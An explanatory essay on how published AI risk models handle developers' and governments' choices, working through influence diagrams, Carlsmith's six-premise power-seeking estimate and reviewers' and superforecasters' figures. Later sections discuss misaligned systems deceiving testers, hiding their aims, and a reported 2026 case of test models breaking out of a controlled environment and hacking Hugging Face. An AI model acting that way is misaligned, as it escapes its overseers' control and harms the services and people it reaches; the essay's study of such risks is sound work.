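# How published AI risk models represent the choices of labs and governments

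## Three ways a choice can enter a risk model

A risk model of AI catastrophe is a structured account of how an AI system could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. It sets out the events that would have to happen and usually attaches probabilities to some of them. Some published models are arguments of about six steps, whose probabilities are multiplied to give one overall probability. Others are large diagrams of linked variables, or stories that follow the AI industry month by month.

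Many of these models focus on misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their designers did not intend. Such a system can cause harm only if a company builds and deploys it and everyone with the power to stop it fails to do so. Governments can regulate the company, ban the technology, fund a race to develop it or sign a treaty. The risk depends on these strategic choices by AI developers and states, so a risk model has to represent them somehow.

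In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain why risk models are useful even though laboratories already test their systems. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a system can do, but capability is only a source of risk. To estimate the risk itself, Murray and colleagues multiply how often someone sets off a harmful chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the amount of harm that results. A regulator can compare the result with a limit. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

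Murray and colleagues want their figures to inform go/no-go decisions on developing and deploying AI. But the developer's decision to deploy is one of the steps in the chain, so it is both an input to the calculation and something the calculation is supposed to inform. Modellers have three main ways of dealing with this circularity.

### One deployment, three ways

In a made-up example, a new AI system is misaligned with probability 0.4. Its developer deploys it with probability 0.65, and a deployed misaligned system causes a catastrophe with probability 0.4. Assume for now that the developer cannot tell whether the system is misaligned, so the probability of deployment is 0.65 either way.

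The last of these figures is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another holds. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). To find the overall risk, multiply the probability of each step given the steps before it:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(deployed | misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned and deployed) = 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.104

Deployment here is a chance node, a point in a model where each possible outcome has a probability. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) states the same rule for a probability tree, that the probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate multiplies probabilities in the same way, but across six premises.

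A figure of 0.104 gives an insurer what it needs, but it is of little use to the developer, because the model treats the developer's own decision as a chance event, like the weather. The figure also doesn't show where the risk comes from. It is the same whether the system is misaligned with probability 0.4 and the developer deploys with probability 0.65, or the other way around, although the first case calls for more caution about release and the second for better engineering.

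The second form is a branch, a point where a model splits into two or more separate continuations, with or without probabilities. The risk is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the developer deploys and 0 if it holds back. A modeller who wants a single figure can weight the branches by 0.65 and 0.35, which gives 0.104 again. AI 2027, a narrative scenario published in 2025, branches into a race ending and a slowdown ending.

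In the third form, deployment is a decision node, a point where a named actor picks an option, so the model gives it no probability. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes decision variables as having no distribution until the agent chooses. In place of the 0.65, the model needs a statement of what the actor wants. Let B be the benefit of deploying and L the loss from a catastrophe, both in whatever unit the developer cares about. If the developer wants the best result on average, it should deploy when B is greater than 0.16 L, where the 0.16 comes from the branches, and hold back when B is smaller.

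### The symbols of an influence diagram

Analysts usually draw decision nodes in an influence diagram, a graph of chance nodes, decision nodes and outcomes, with arrows showing which nodes bear on which others. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, by Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, traces the method to 1973, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute used it to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. In the convention the review describes, rectangles represent decisions, ovals represent chance variables, and diamonds represent the decision-maker's preferences over outcomes and are called value nodes.

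The meaning of an arrow depends on the shape it points to. An arrow into an oval means that the oval's probabilities depend on what is at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a diamond means that the value depends on what is at the tail. An arrow into a rectangle means that the decision-maker knows what is at the tail when choosing.

For the deployment example, the diagram has an oval for misalignment, a rectangle for deployment, an oval for catastrophe and a diamond for value. Arrows run from misalignment and deployment to catastrophe, and from deployment and catastrophe to value. No arrow runs from misalignment to deployment, because the developer cannot see whether its system is misaligned. If the developer runs a safety test, the diagram gains an oval for the test result, with an arrow from misalignment and another to deployment.

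That second arrow can change the answer a good deal, as an example that Bielza and colleagues work through shows. An electric utility must choose between a conventional reactor, an advanced one and none:

| Reactor | Outcome | Probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Success | 0.98 | $8 billion |
| Conventional | Failure | 0.02 | −$4 billion |
| Advanced | Success | 0.66 | $12 billion |
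| Advanced | Limited accident | 0.244 | −$6 billion |
| Advanced | Major accident | 0.096 | −$10 billion |

With no further information, the conventional reactor has the higher expected value, at $7.76 billion compared with roughly $5.5 billion for the advanced one. But the firm can first pay $1 billion to test the advanced design's components. Its best plan is to run the test, then build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent and the conventional one otherwise. This plan has an expected value of $8.13 billion after the cost of the test. The solution to a decision node is a plan like this, which specifies an option for each thing the actor might learn.

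A decision tree shows the same information as an influence diagram in a different layout. *Simple influence diagram*, a guide from the modelling software maker Lumina, describes the two as complementary because the tree displays every option and outcome as a separate line, while the influence diagram makes the dependencies easier to see. Trees get big quickly. The reactor problem has only five variables, but its tree has 21 distinct paths.

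### Observing a choice and setting it

In the deployment example, the developer knew nothing about its system's alignment. Suppose its tests now detect some misalignment, so it deploys a misaligned system with probability 0.5 and an aligned one with probability 0.75. Overall, it still deploys 65 per cent of the time, since 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65.

An outsider who sees the developer deploy the system can infer that the tests probably went well. The probability that the system is misaligned falls from 0.4 to 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31, and the risk of catastrophe given that observation is about 0.12. If instead a government orders the release, or a thief steals the system and releases it, the release gives no evidence about the tests, so the probability of misalignment stays at 0.4 and the risk is 0.16.

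The government's order is an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value rather than observing that it has that value. Statisticians write the probability of catastrophe as P(catastrophe | deployed) when deployment is observed and P(catastrophe | do(deployed)) when it is set by intervention. Hammond and colleagues describe the simplest kind of intervention as surgery on the graph, which fixes the variable and cuts every arrow leading into it. In the example, this removes the arrow from the test result to the release.

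The gap between observing a choice and forcing it can be larger than the one between 0.12 and 0.16. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, work through a case of military deterrence. A state is strong or weak with equal probability, and it warns an adversary in explicit or vague terms. In the pattern of behaviour they examine, only a strong state sends explicit warnings, and the adversary attacks only a weak one, whatever the wording. The state's payoff is 1 if nobody attacks it and −1 if it is attacked while weak. Its expected payoff is 1 when it is observed to send an explicit warning, but 0 if allies force it to send one regardless of its strength, because half the time it is weak and the adversary attacks anyway. An adviser who looked only at past warnings would wrongly conclude that explicit wording deters attacks.

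A choice at a decision node counts as an intervention. But according to Analytica's *What is an influence diagram?*, an arrow from A to B in such a diagram means that knowing A would change one's belief about B, not necessarily that A causes B. *Agent Incentives* (2021) makes the same point about influence diagrams in general, and calls those whose arrows do represent causes "causal influence diagrams". So a reader who wants to know what a pause or a treaty would do must first check whether the arrows leading out of it represent causes.

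### A rival, and the question of whom the model advises

We can add a rival to the simple case, where the developer has no test. If the developer holds back, the rival deploys an equally risky system half the time. If the developer deploys, the rival adds no further risk. The risk in the deploy branch stays at 0.16, while the risk in the hold-back branch rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. Weighted by the branch probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the single figure becomes 0.65 × 0.16 + 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.132.

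| | First developer deploys | First developer holds back | Single figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.16 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Rival deploys half the time | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.132 |

Holding back now reduces the risk by 0.08, half as much as before, and the developer has to weigh that reduction against the benefits forgone. In the earlier notation, the developer should deploy when B is greater than 0.08 L. A rival therefore raises the total risk and weakens the first developer's reason for restraint. The single figure shows only the first of these effects.

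The rival's choice is a chance node with a probability of 0.5, but in a model built for the rival's managers, the same choice would be a decision node. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines decision variables as those settled by decisions that the model informs. Under this definition, only the choices of people who will use the model go in rectangles, as decision nodes. Everyone else's choices go in ovals, as chance nodes, however deliberate they are.

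In the reactor problem, too, the utility decides what to build, but residents of a town downwind should treat that choice as a chance event if they trust the utility to follow its best plan. They should assign a probability of 0.6 to an advanced reactor, because the plan is to build one only if the test result is excellent, which has a probability of 0.6.

The same few assumptions about the world give different answers for different clients, so a modeller has to name the client. For the first developer, the choice is worth 0.08, the difference between its two branches. If the client is the rival, and the first developer has not yet moved, the first developer's 0.65 goes back into an oval. The rival then compares always deploying when the other holds back, for a total risk of 0.16, with never deploying, for a total of 0.104, so its choice is worth 0.056. A government that could make both companies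 hold back would be choosing between a risk of 0.132 and a risk of 0.

*A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) models the same choice first as chance and then as a decision, within one piece of software. In the problem, the defender moves, the attacker moves, and the defender moves again. To predict the attack, the analyst marks the attacker's node as the decision and both of the defender's nodes as chance. Then, to advise the defender on the opening move, the analyst marks that node as the decision and feeds in the predicted attack.

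Adversarial risk analysis, the method behind this, is probably the most developed account of how to fill in the rival's oval. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes an analyst who works for one side, the client. The analyst needs a probability for each action the opponent might take, probabilities for the outcomes given both sides' choices, and the client's preferences. The client then picks the option with the best expected result. Banks and colleagues call the probabilities of the opponent's actions the hardest of these to obtain. One way to estimate them is to draw many possible sets of aims and beliefs for the opponent, work out the best move for each, and count how often each move comes up. If deployment were the rival laboratory's best move in 500 of 1,000 draws, that would give the 0.5.

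The alternative is to give the rival a decision node too. Vonk and colleagues do this with their deterrence case, drawing the adversary's attack first as a chance node and then as a second agent's decision, with its own value node. The model can then represent each side responding to the other. However, the modeller must specify the adversary's payoffs, and the solution may not be unique. Even this small game has eight Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Banks and colleagues list multiple equilibria among the long-standing criticisms of game theory, along with its assumption that the players know one another's beliefs. Nobody outside a rival laboratory can claim to know its beliefs, which is a fair reason to prefer the one-sided method when the client is a single company.

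The one-sided method has its own weakness. The probability of 0.5 describes the rival's behavior under present expectations, which might change if the first developer publicly promised to hold back. Vonk and colleagues distinguish interventions made after the players have settled their strategies from those made before, which let the players adjust. A treaty announced a year ahead gives them that chance, so a probability estimated without the treaty may be a poor guide to what happens under it.

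### Choices without a node

Two further forms are easier to miss. In one, the modeller fixes a choice as an assumption. If the example assumes deployment, the calculation becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which covers only the deploy branch. This is fine as long as the number is labelled "given deployment". Without that label, 0.16 looks like a forecast, and it is about one and a half times the 0.104 that the full set of assumptions gives when there is no rival. Assumptions about governments can also go unstated. A model that never mentions regulation in effect assumes a particular amount of it, often none.

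A simulation can replace the choice with a behavioural rule. The simplest opponent Banks and colleagues consider is an auction bidder who does not think strategically and offers some fraction of what the item is worth to him. A simulated rival AI company might deploy whenever it is less than six months behind the leader. If the program draws that lag uniformly between zero and twelve months, the rival deploys in half the runs, so the simulation produces the 0.5 used in the worked example without anyone entering it.

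Unlike a fixed probability, a rule can respond to circumstances. If limits on chip sales, for example, raised the longest possible lag to twenty-four months, the same rule would have the rival deploying a quarter of the time, which would lower the hold-back branch from 0.08 to 0.04. But the six-month threshold is itself a guess about how the company decides. Banks and colleagues call this kind of doubt concept uncertainty, and it can change the estimate as much as the chip limits do. With the original range of lags, an analyst who thinks the rival is equally likely to follow the rule or to deploy in every case should put the hold-back branch at 0.12.

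## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and the numbers others gave it

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) splits the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Every premise is a chance node.

The argument is about APS systems, Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what it would gain from power over people.

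| Premise | Probability | Running product | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Technology |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Both, mainly technology |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Both |
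| High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Both |
| Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | Both |
| Catastrophe: the disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Neither (a value judgement) |

Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives the estimate of about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that somebody deploys by accident. He also warns readers not to rely on the number. When he used low and high probabilities for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

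In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premises changed. Timelines and Incentives can't account for the rise alone, because even if both were certain, the other four figures would multiply to only 9.9 per cent. Either he raised at least one of those four, or he gave more weight to catastrophes the six premises don't cover.

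### Where the choices sit

No premise is worded as a decision by a company or a government. The timelines premise is the closest to purely technical, although a government could in principle delay what becomes possible by banning the research.

Carlsmith's 80 per cent for the Incentives premise is the probability that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, not that anyone will try to build one. In his sense, if people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safer ones. His 20 per cent for the premise being false comes mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be very useful, which is a question about technology. The decision to build has no premise of its own, and the argument moves directly from strong incentives to systems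 that somebody has already built and deployed.

Alignment difficulty is mostly an engineering question, but whether a system looks attractive to deploy depends on who is judging it. Carlsmith lists factors that would make a system whose alignment is in doubt less attractive, such as regulation, liability and public backlash, and factors that would make it more attractive, such as competition. A strict liability law would therefore lower the probability of this premise even if no one learned anything new about alignment.

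The high-impact failures premise requires that someone has deployed a dangerous system, and much of Carlsmith's reasoning for its 65 per cent probability concerns how developers behave under pressure. The premise also requires that society has responded badly to earlier, smaller failures. Carlsmith calls these warning shots and expects many of them.

Disempowerment depends on what people do once the damage is serious. After a bad failure, Carlsmith expects companies to recall products, legislators to pass laws and perhaps governments to agree on bans they would not have considered before. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use much less nuclear power, and that people have held back from cloning humans. But he thinks correction could fail if AI capabilities grow so quickly that people have little time to learn from each failure. It could also fail if safe systems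 cost more or work less well, because careful developers would then fall behind careless ones, whose systems would keep spreading unless governments or companies coordinate. His 40 per cent estimate for disempowerment averages over good and bad government responses.

A liability law, for example, would affect at least three of Carlsmith's six probabilities. To estimate how much the law would reduce the risk, a government would have to guess the change in each one, because the probabilities already include some unstated amount of regulation.

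The choices are even harder to see in shorter versions of the argument. Carlsmith's appendix has one with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65 per cent), alignment is much harder than building something that looks attractive to deploy (35 per cent), and deployed misaligned systems then disempower humanity catastrophically (20 per cent). These multiply to 4.6 per cent, close to the six-premise estimate. The third premise combines the developer's decision, society's response to early failures and the value judgement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) restates the argument with no separate step for incentives or deployment. In this version, capable systems develop misaligned goals, seek power and disempower humanity, so a reader could take it as a forecast about machines alone.

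### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, sent a draft to outside readers and asked for comments and their own probabilities on the same premises. Twelve of the reviews are public. In the table below, the total is the reviewer's overall probability, which need not equal the product of the other figures. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered using a three-premise version and put the total at 77 per cent or more. He chose his six separate figures quickly to make a point about method.

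| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
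| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

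The twelfth reviewer, an anonymous computer scientist, gave several answers only as upper or lower bounds, with a total below 0.001 per cent.

We can see which disagreements matter most by putting the reviewers' figures into Carlsmith's product one premise at a time and leaving his other figures alone. We have to substitute High-impact failures and Disempowerment together, because reviewers divided the same optimism differently between the two premises. The software engineer expected warning shots to prevent most big failures, but thought disempowerment would probably follow any that still happened. Aschenbrenner thought big failures fairly likely and expected people to correct them. The two figures multiply to 9 per cent for the engineer and 13 per cent for Aschenbrenner, so they are closer than they appear when each premise is compared separately.

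| Figures replaced in Carlsmith's product | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Incentives | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 1.9% | 11.6% |
| High-impact failures and Disempowerment | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| Catastrophe | 2.7% | 5.4% |

These ranges leave out Thorstad and the computer scientist. In percentage points, the two premises about deployment and correction have the widest ranges, followed by alignment difficulty. Ranges depend heavily on the most extreme reviewers, so a second check uses the variance in the logarithms of the reviewers' products. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so this variance can be divided among the premises. For the nine reviewers other than Thorstad with a full set of figures, High-impact failures and Disempowerment together account for 43 per cent of the variance, Alignment difficulty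 for 24, Timelines for 19, Catastrophe for 10 and Incentives for 4.

Thorstad's figures would dominate the calculation if they were included. They multiply to a total over 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the largest single difference is a factor of 400 on alignment difficulty. Thorstad doubts that AI systems would seek power. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results that are claimed to show that agents with many different goals would seek power. His 0.5 per cent for Disempowerment is also 80 times lower than Carlsmith's, but someone with his doubts could give that figure without any special confidence in governments.

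The table shows which premises the reviewers disagreed about, but not whether they disagreed about technology or about human choices, because each premise mixes the two and the reviewers gave each premise a single number. Aschenbrenner expected correction to be fairly easy unless capabilities grow extremely fast or many AI systems keep up a deception together for a long time. His reasons included competition between AI systems, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from AI. Only some of those are decisions. Neel Nanda suggested giving warning shots their own premise, which would have separated out at least one part of the human response.

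Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion as the table. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3 per cent, later adjusted to about 4. He attributed the difference mainly to being more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. Ben Garfinkel wrote in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part. He still estimated 0.4 per cent, because he expected APS systems to arrive later than Carlsmith did and thought it might be easy to train them not to seek power.

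Garfinkel also raised a case that the premises handle badly, asking whether humanity would count as disempowered if artificial minds ended up running the world as they do in *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about an economy of emulated human brains. Carlsmith replied that a takeover through many voluntary trades, which most people would have rejected on reflection, is an edge case for his definitions and might well matter in practice. Ben Levinstein likewise wanted more attention to the possibility that people simply hand power to AI systems. In such scenarios, people make a long series of ordinary decisions whose combined result few of them wanted, rather than failing to stop a rogue system. It is unclear whether such a future counts towards the 5 per cent.

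### The superforecasters

Most of the reviewers already worked on AI or the philosophy around it. To get a different kind of judgement, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one took part, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts. They answered separately in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge one another and other superforecasters could join in. In May 2023, it took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith published the results later that year.

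| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, Sept 2022 | Middle half of answers, Sept 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 35–90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 70–95% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 39–70% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 5–50% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 1–29% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 20–98% | 40% |
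| Total | 5% | 0.3% | | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises and much less worried about the later ones. Their May 2023 medians for Timelines, Incentives and Alignment difficulty multiply to 42 per cent, twice Carlsmith's 21 per cent. Their medians for High-impact failures and Disempowerment multiply to about 1 per cent, roughly a twentieth of his 26 per cent. Replacing his estimates for just those last two premises with theirs would lower his total from 5 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

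They also disagreed with one another most about the same two premises. Because the estimate multiplies the premises' probabilities together, the ratio between two people's figures for a premise determines how much that disagreement changes the result. Across the middle half of the September answers, the highest figure was about 29 times the lowest for Disempowerment and 10 times the lowest for High-impact failures. The ratio was less than 3 for Timelines and less than 2 for Alignment difficulty.

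This is better evidence than the reviewers' table that people differ mainly over what happens after dangerous systems exist. It doesn't show that they differ over human choices in particular, since a forecaster could give a low figure for Disempowerment because he or she expects AI systems to be too weak to take over or expects governments to step in. The gap on Catastrophe is 40 per cent against 95, but Carlsmith regarded that premise as largely a question of ethics and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

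The medians for the individual premises are also poor inputs to a single calculation. Each can come from a different person, so their product need not match the median total. The product was lower than the median total in May (0.2 per cent against 1 per cent) but higher in September (0.9 per cent against 0.3 per cent).

Carlsmith wrote that the results had changed his view somewhat, but not heavily. The written arguments he had read so far hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He did become a little more sceptical of his own reasoning.

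### Do long chains push estimates down?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that the method itself produces low numbers. People who want to seem reasonable tend to give each premise a probability near one half, which pushes the total for n premises towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 per cent for six premises and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between them, and Soares suspects that it came mostly from the number of steps, an error called the multi-stage fallacy.

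His remedy is to let the later probabilities become extreme. If the world has already followed the first few steps of someone's story, whatever caused those steps is probably still present, which makes the rest of the story much more likely. Soares found the problem in his own figures, where his three-premise answer was 77 per cent but his quick six-premise answers multiplied to only 69 per cent. He thought even 77 was probably too low.

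Carlsmith had already tried rewording the premises as reasons for optimism, so that humanity avoids the catastrophe if any one of them holds. Soares replied that this keeps the same bias, because catastrophe still requires every step to go wrong. He wanted to see an argument in which survival also depends on several conditions holding at once. In his example, these were at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that tackles it seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put the chance of survival at 22.5 per cent.

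In replies published alongside the comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims really do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, the right response is to multiply the probabilities. He thought an argument should be divided where it naturally divides, and that the arrival of advanced AI, the difficulty of alignment and humanity's failure to cope were separate claims in any version. He also objected that the survival argument assumes what it needs to show, because its three conditions aren't all necessary. For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

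The six premises don't force a low answer, since Lifland's figures multiply to 30 per cent and Kokotajlo's to 44 per cent. Carlsmith's own total hardly changed when he cut the premises to three, although that is weak evidence because he already knew what total he believed. But Kokotajlo's overall probability was 65 per cent, well above his product, and some superforecasters had proportionally much bigger gaps. One gave six figures that multiply to 0.4 per cent and an overall answer of 15 per cent. Another's figures multiply to 0.007 per cent, with an overall answer of 5 per cent. A third gave an overall answer of 12 per cent, below a product of 16 per cent. So at least some people believe totals that don't match the product of their premises, and we can't tell from the published figures alone which of the two numbers to trust.

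Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters to estimate the risk in fewer steps. They put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 40 per cent and, if it arrives by then, the chance that loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 per cent. Multiplied together, these give 2.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on the six premises. We would expect a higher figure if Soares's objection is right, but the later deadline would also raise it, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

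### When one cause raises several premises

A race between AI developers could raise the probability of three of Carlsmith's six premises at once, by making dangerous systems more attractive to deploy, high-impact failures more likely, and those failures harder to correct.

Suppose there is an even chance of a race, and that a race raises the probabilities of the three middle premises as shown in the table below. The averages in the third column are Carlsmith's figures. His other three premises keep their original probabilities.

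| | With a race | Without a race | Simple average | Conditional on earlier premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 40% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 10% | 40% | 62% |
| Total for all six premises | 18.7% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 9.5% |

A forecaster who averages over the two cases at each premise gets 5.1 per cent, as Carlsmith did. But the average of 18.7 and 0.4 is 9.5 per cent, so this method misses almost half the risk. It does so because it assumes even odds of a race at every premise. In this example, alignment difficulty is three times as likely to hold in a race, so once we assume that it holds, the chance of a race rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If high-impact failures follow, it rises to 87 per cent. Updating the odds in this way gives the figures in the last column, which multiply to the correct 9.5 per cent.

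Multiplying the premises' probabilities can account for a common cause, but only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith defines his numbers that way, though he warns in the report that people may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In reply to Soares, he named fast growth in AI capabilities and general civilisational incompetence as possible common causes. He was also considering revising his 40 per cent for Disempowerment to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. The published figures don't show how much of this dependence they already include.

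A trillion-dollar failure could also frighten governments into acting, which would make disempowerment less likely. Carlsmith said he could imagine research bans and even threats of bombing after a rogue AI had killed 50 million people. Soares replied that the range of capability in which an AI could do that much damage but not kill everyone was too narrow to expect one to fall within it, and he cited the response to COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that society learns from disasters at all. A forecaster has to weigh how much a failure would frighten people against what it would reveal about a society that had let it happen. The anonymous software engineer seems to have put most weight on what it would reveal, giving 10 per cent for High-impact failures and 90 per cent for Disempowerment if such failures occur.

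In his replies, Carlsmith suggested that a good argument should make such common causes separate premises. Network models can do this by giving the race a node with arrows to everything it affects. In the example, this would show that nearly all of the risk comes from the worlds with a race. Even the correct total of 9.5 per cent doesn't show this. A government deciding whether to negotiate an end to the race would need to know that the risk is 18.7 per cent with a race and 0.4 per cent without one, and that the race causes the difference.

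## The premise that developers deploy despite the danger

The deployment premise is the claim in a risk argument that somebody will deploy an AI system despite its danger. It needs a defence, because people usually avoid technology they can't make safe. Carlsmith opens his chapter on deployment with this objection. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we wouldn't expect constant plane crashes, because people wouldn't fly. If house-cleaning robots tended to kill cats, companies would have trouble selling them. Developers also pay for safety failures. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly, and customers cancelled tens of billions of dollars more in orders.

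Carlsmith worries about systems that do well in tests and seem likely to bring profit, power or social benefits, but would seek power in some situation that arises after release. He accepts that nobody will deliberately release a system that is obviously useless.

### What counts as deployment

Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves the laboratory and gains influence over the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. Deployment can be gradual, as with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which a few people could use before others. He treats deployment as a single moment to keep the argument simple.

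A system could also break out of its training environment without anyone releasing it. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment, and his six premises don't cover it. The developer has still made choices, such as whether to train the system and how securely to contain it, but a risk model whose only decision is whether to release the system leaves those choices out.

Something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened, according to a later Fortune report (2026). OpenAI has since deactivated one of the models involved, which it had never released.

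Carlsmith would rather see failures before deployment than after, because the developer has more control over the system during testing. But good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a system is safe. The system may be hiding its aims, or it may meet an opportunity after release that the tests didn't cover.

### What the developer believes and what it stands to gain

Carlsmith supposes that a company or government has a system that is in fact misaligned, and asks why the developer would release the system. He divides the reasons into what the decision-makers believe about the system and which costs and benefits they care about.

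Developers' beliefs about the danger depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are and how closely the tests resemble real use. People who have already seen alignment failures are more likely to look for them. The system may also have deceived its testers.

The benefits of deploying a system include profit, power, prestige, cures for diseases and the excitement of discovery. Decision-makers may also want to keep up with a competitor, or to stop one from releasing a similar system first. They can expect some of these benefits even from a misaligned system. A company might profit from it for a while before it misbehaves, or expect any misbehaviour to be small and easy to contain. The downsides include lost sales, lawsuits and regulation, as well as harm to the public and to the decision-makers' own families.

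### The risk factors

Carlsmith groups several especially important factors under four headings. The first covers competition and externalities (costs that fall on other people). A company that releases a risky system keeps the profit, while everyone shares the danger. Carlsmith compares this with carbon emissions, but he points out that a developer could also die in an AI catastrophe, whereas emitters suffer little from their own emissions. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to be careful, but one release may add only slightly to the total risk, and some people will knowingly accept a small chance of death in return for power, glory or a scientific discovery.

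Competition makes this worse because time spent on safety could have gone to making systems more capable. If one developer cuts back on safety to get ahead, its rivals have a reason to do the same, which puts more pressure on the first. Carlsmith doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces prevent it.

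The number of developers matters because caution varies. If ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This made-up calculation probably overstates the effect, because developers' choices aren't independent. For example, if alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easier for all of them. But with enough developers, the outcome still depends heavily on the least careful one.

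Obviously bad systems stay off the market because they are not useful, but a system that does well in tests is useful enough to be hard to resist. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. People would want to use them during a pandemic or a war, even if they would seize power given the chance, and each use would give the chimpanzees a little more influence.

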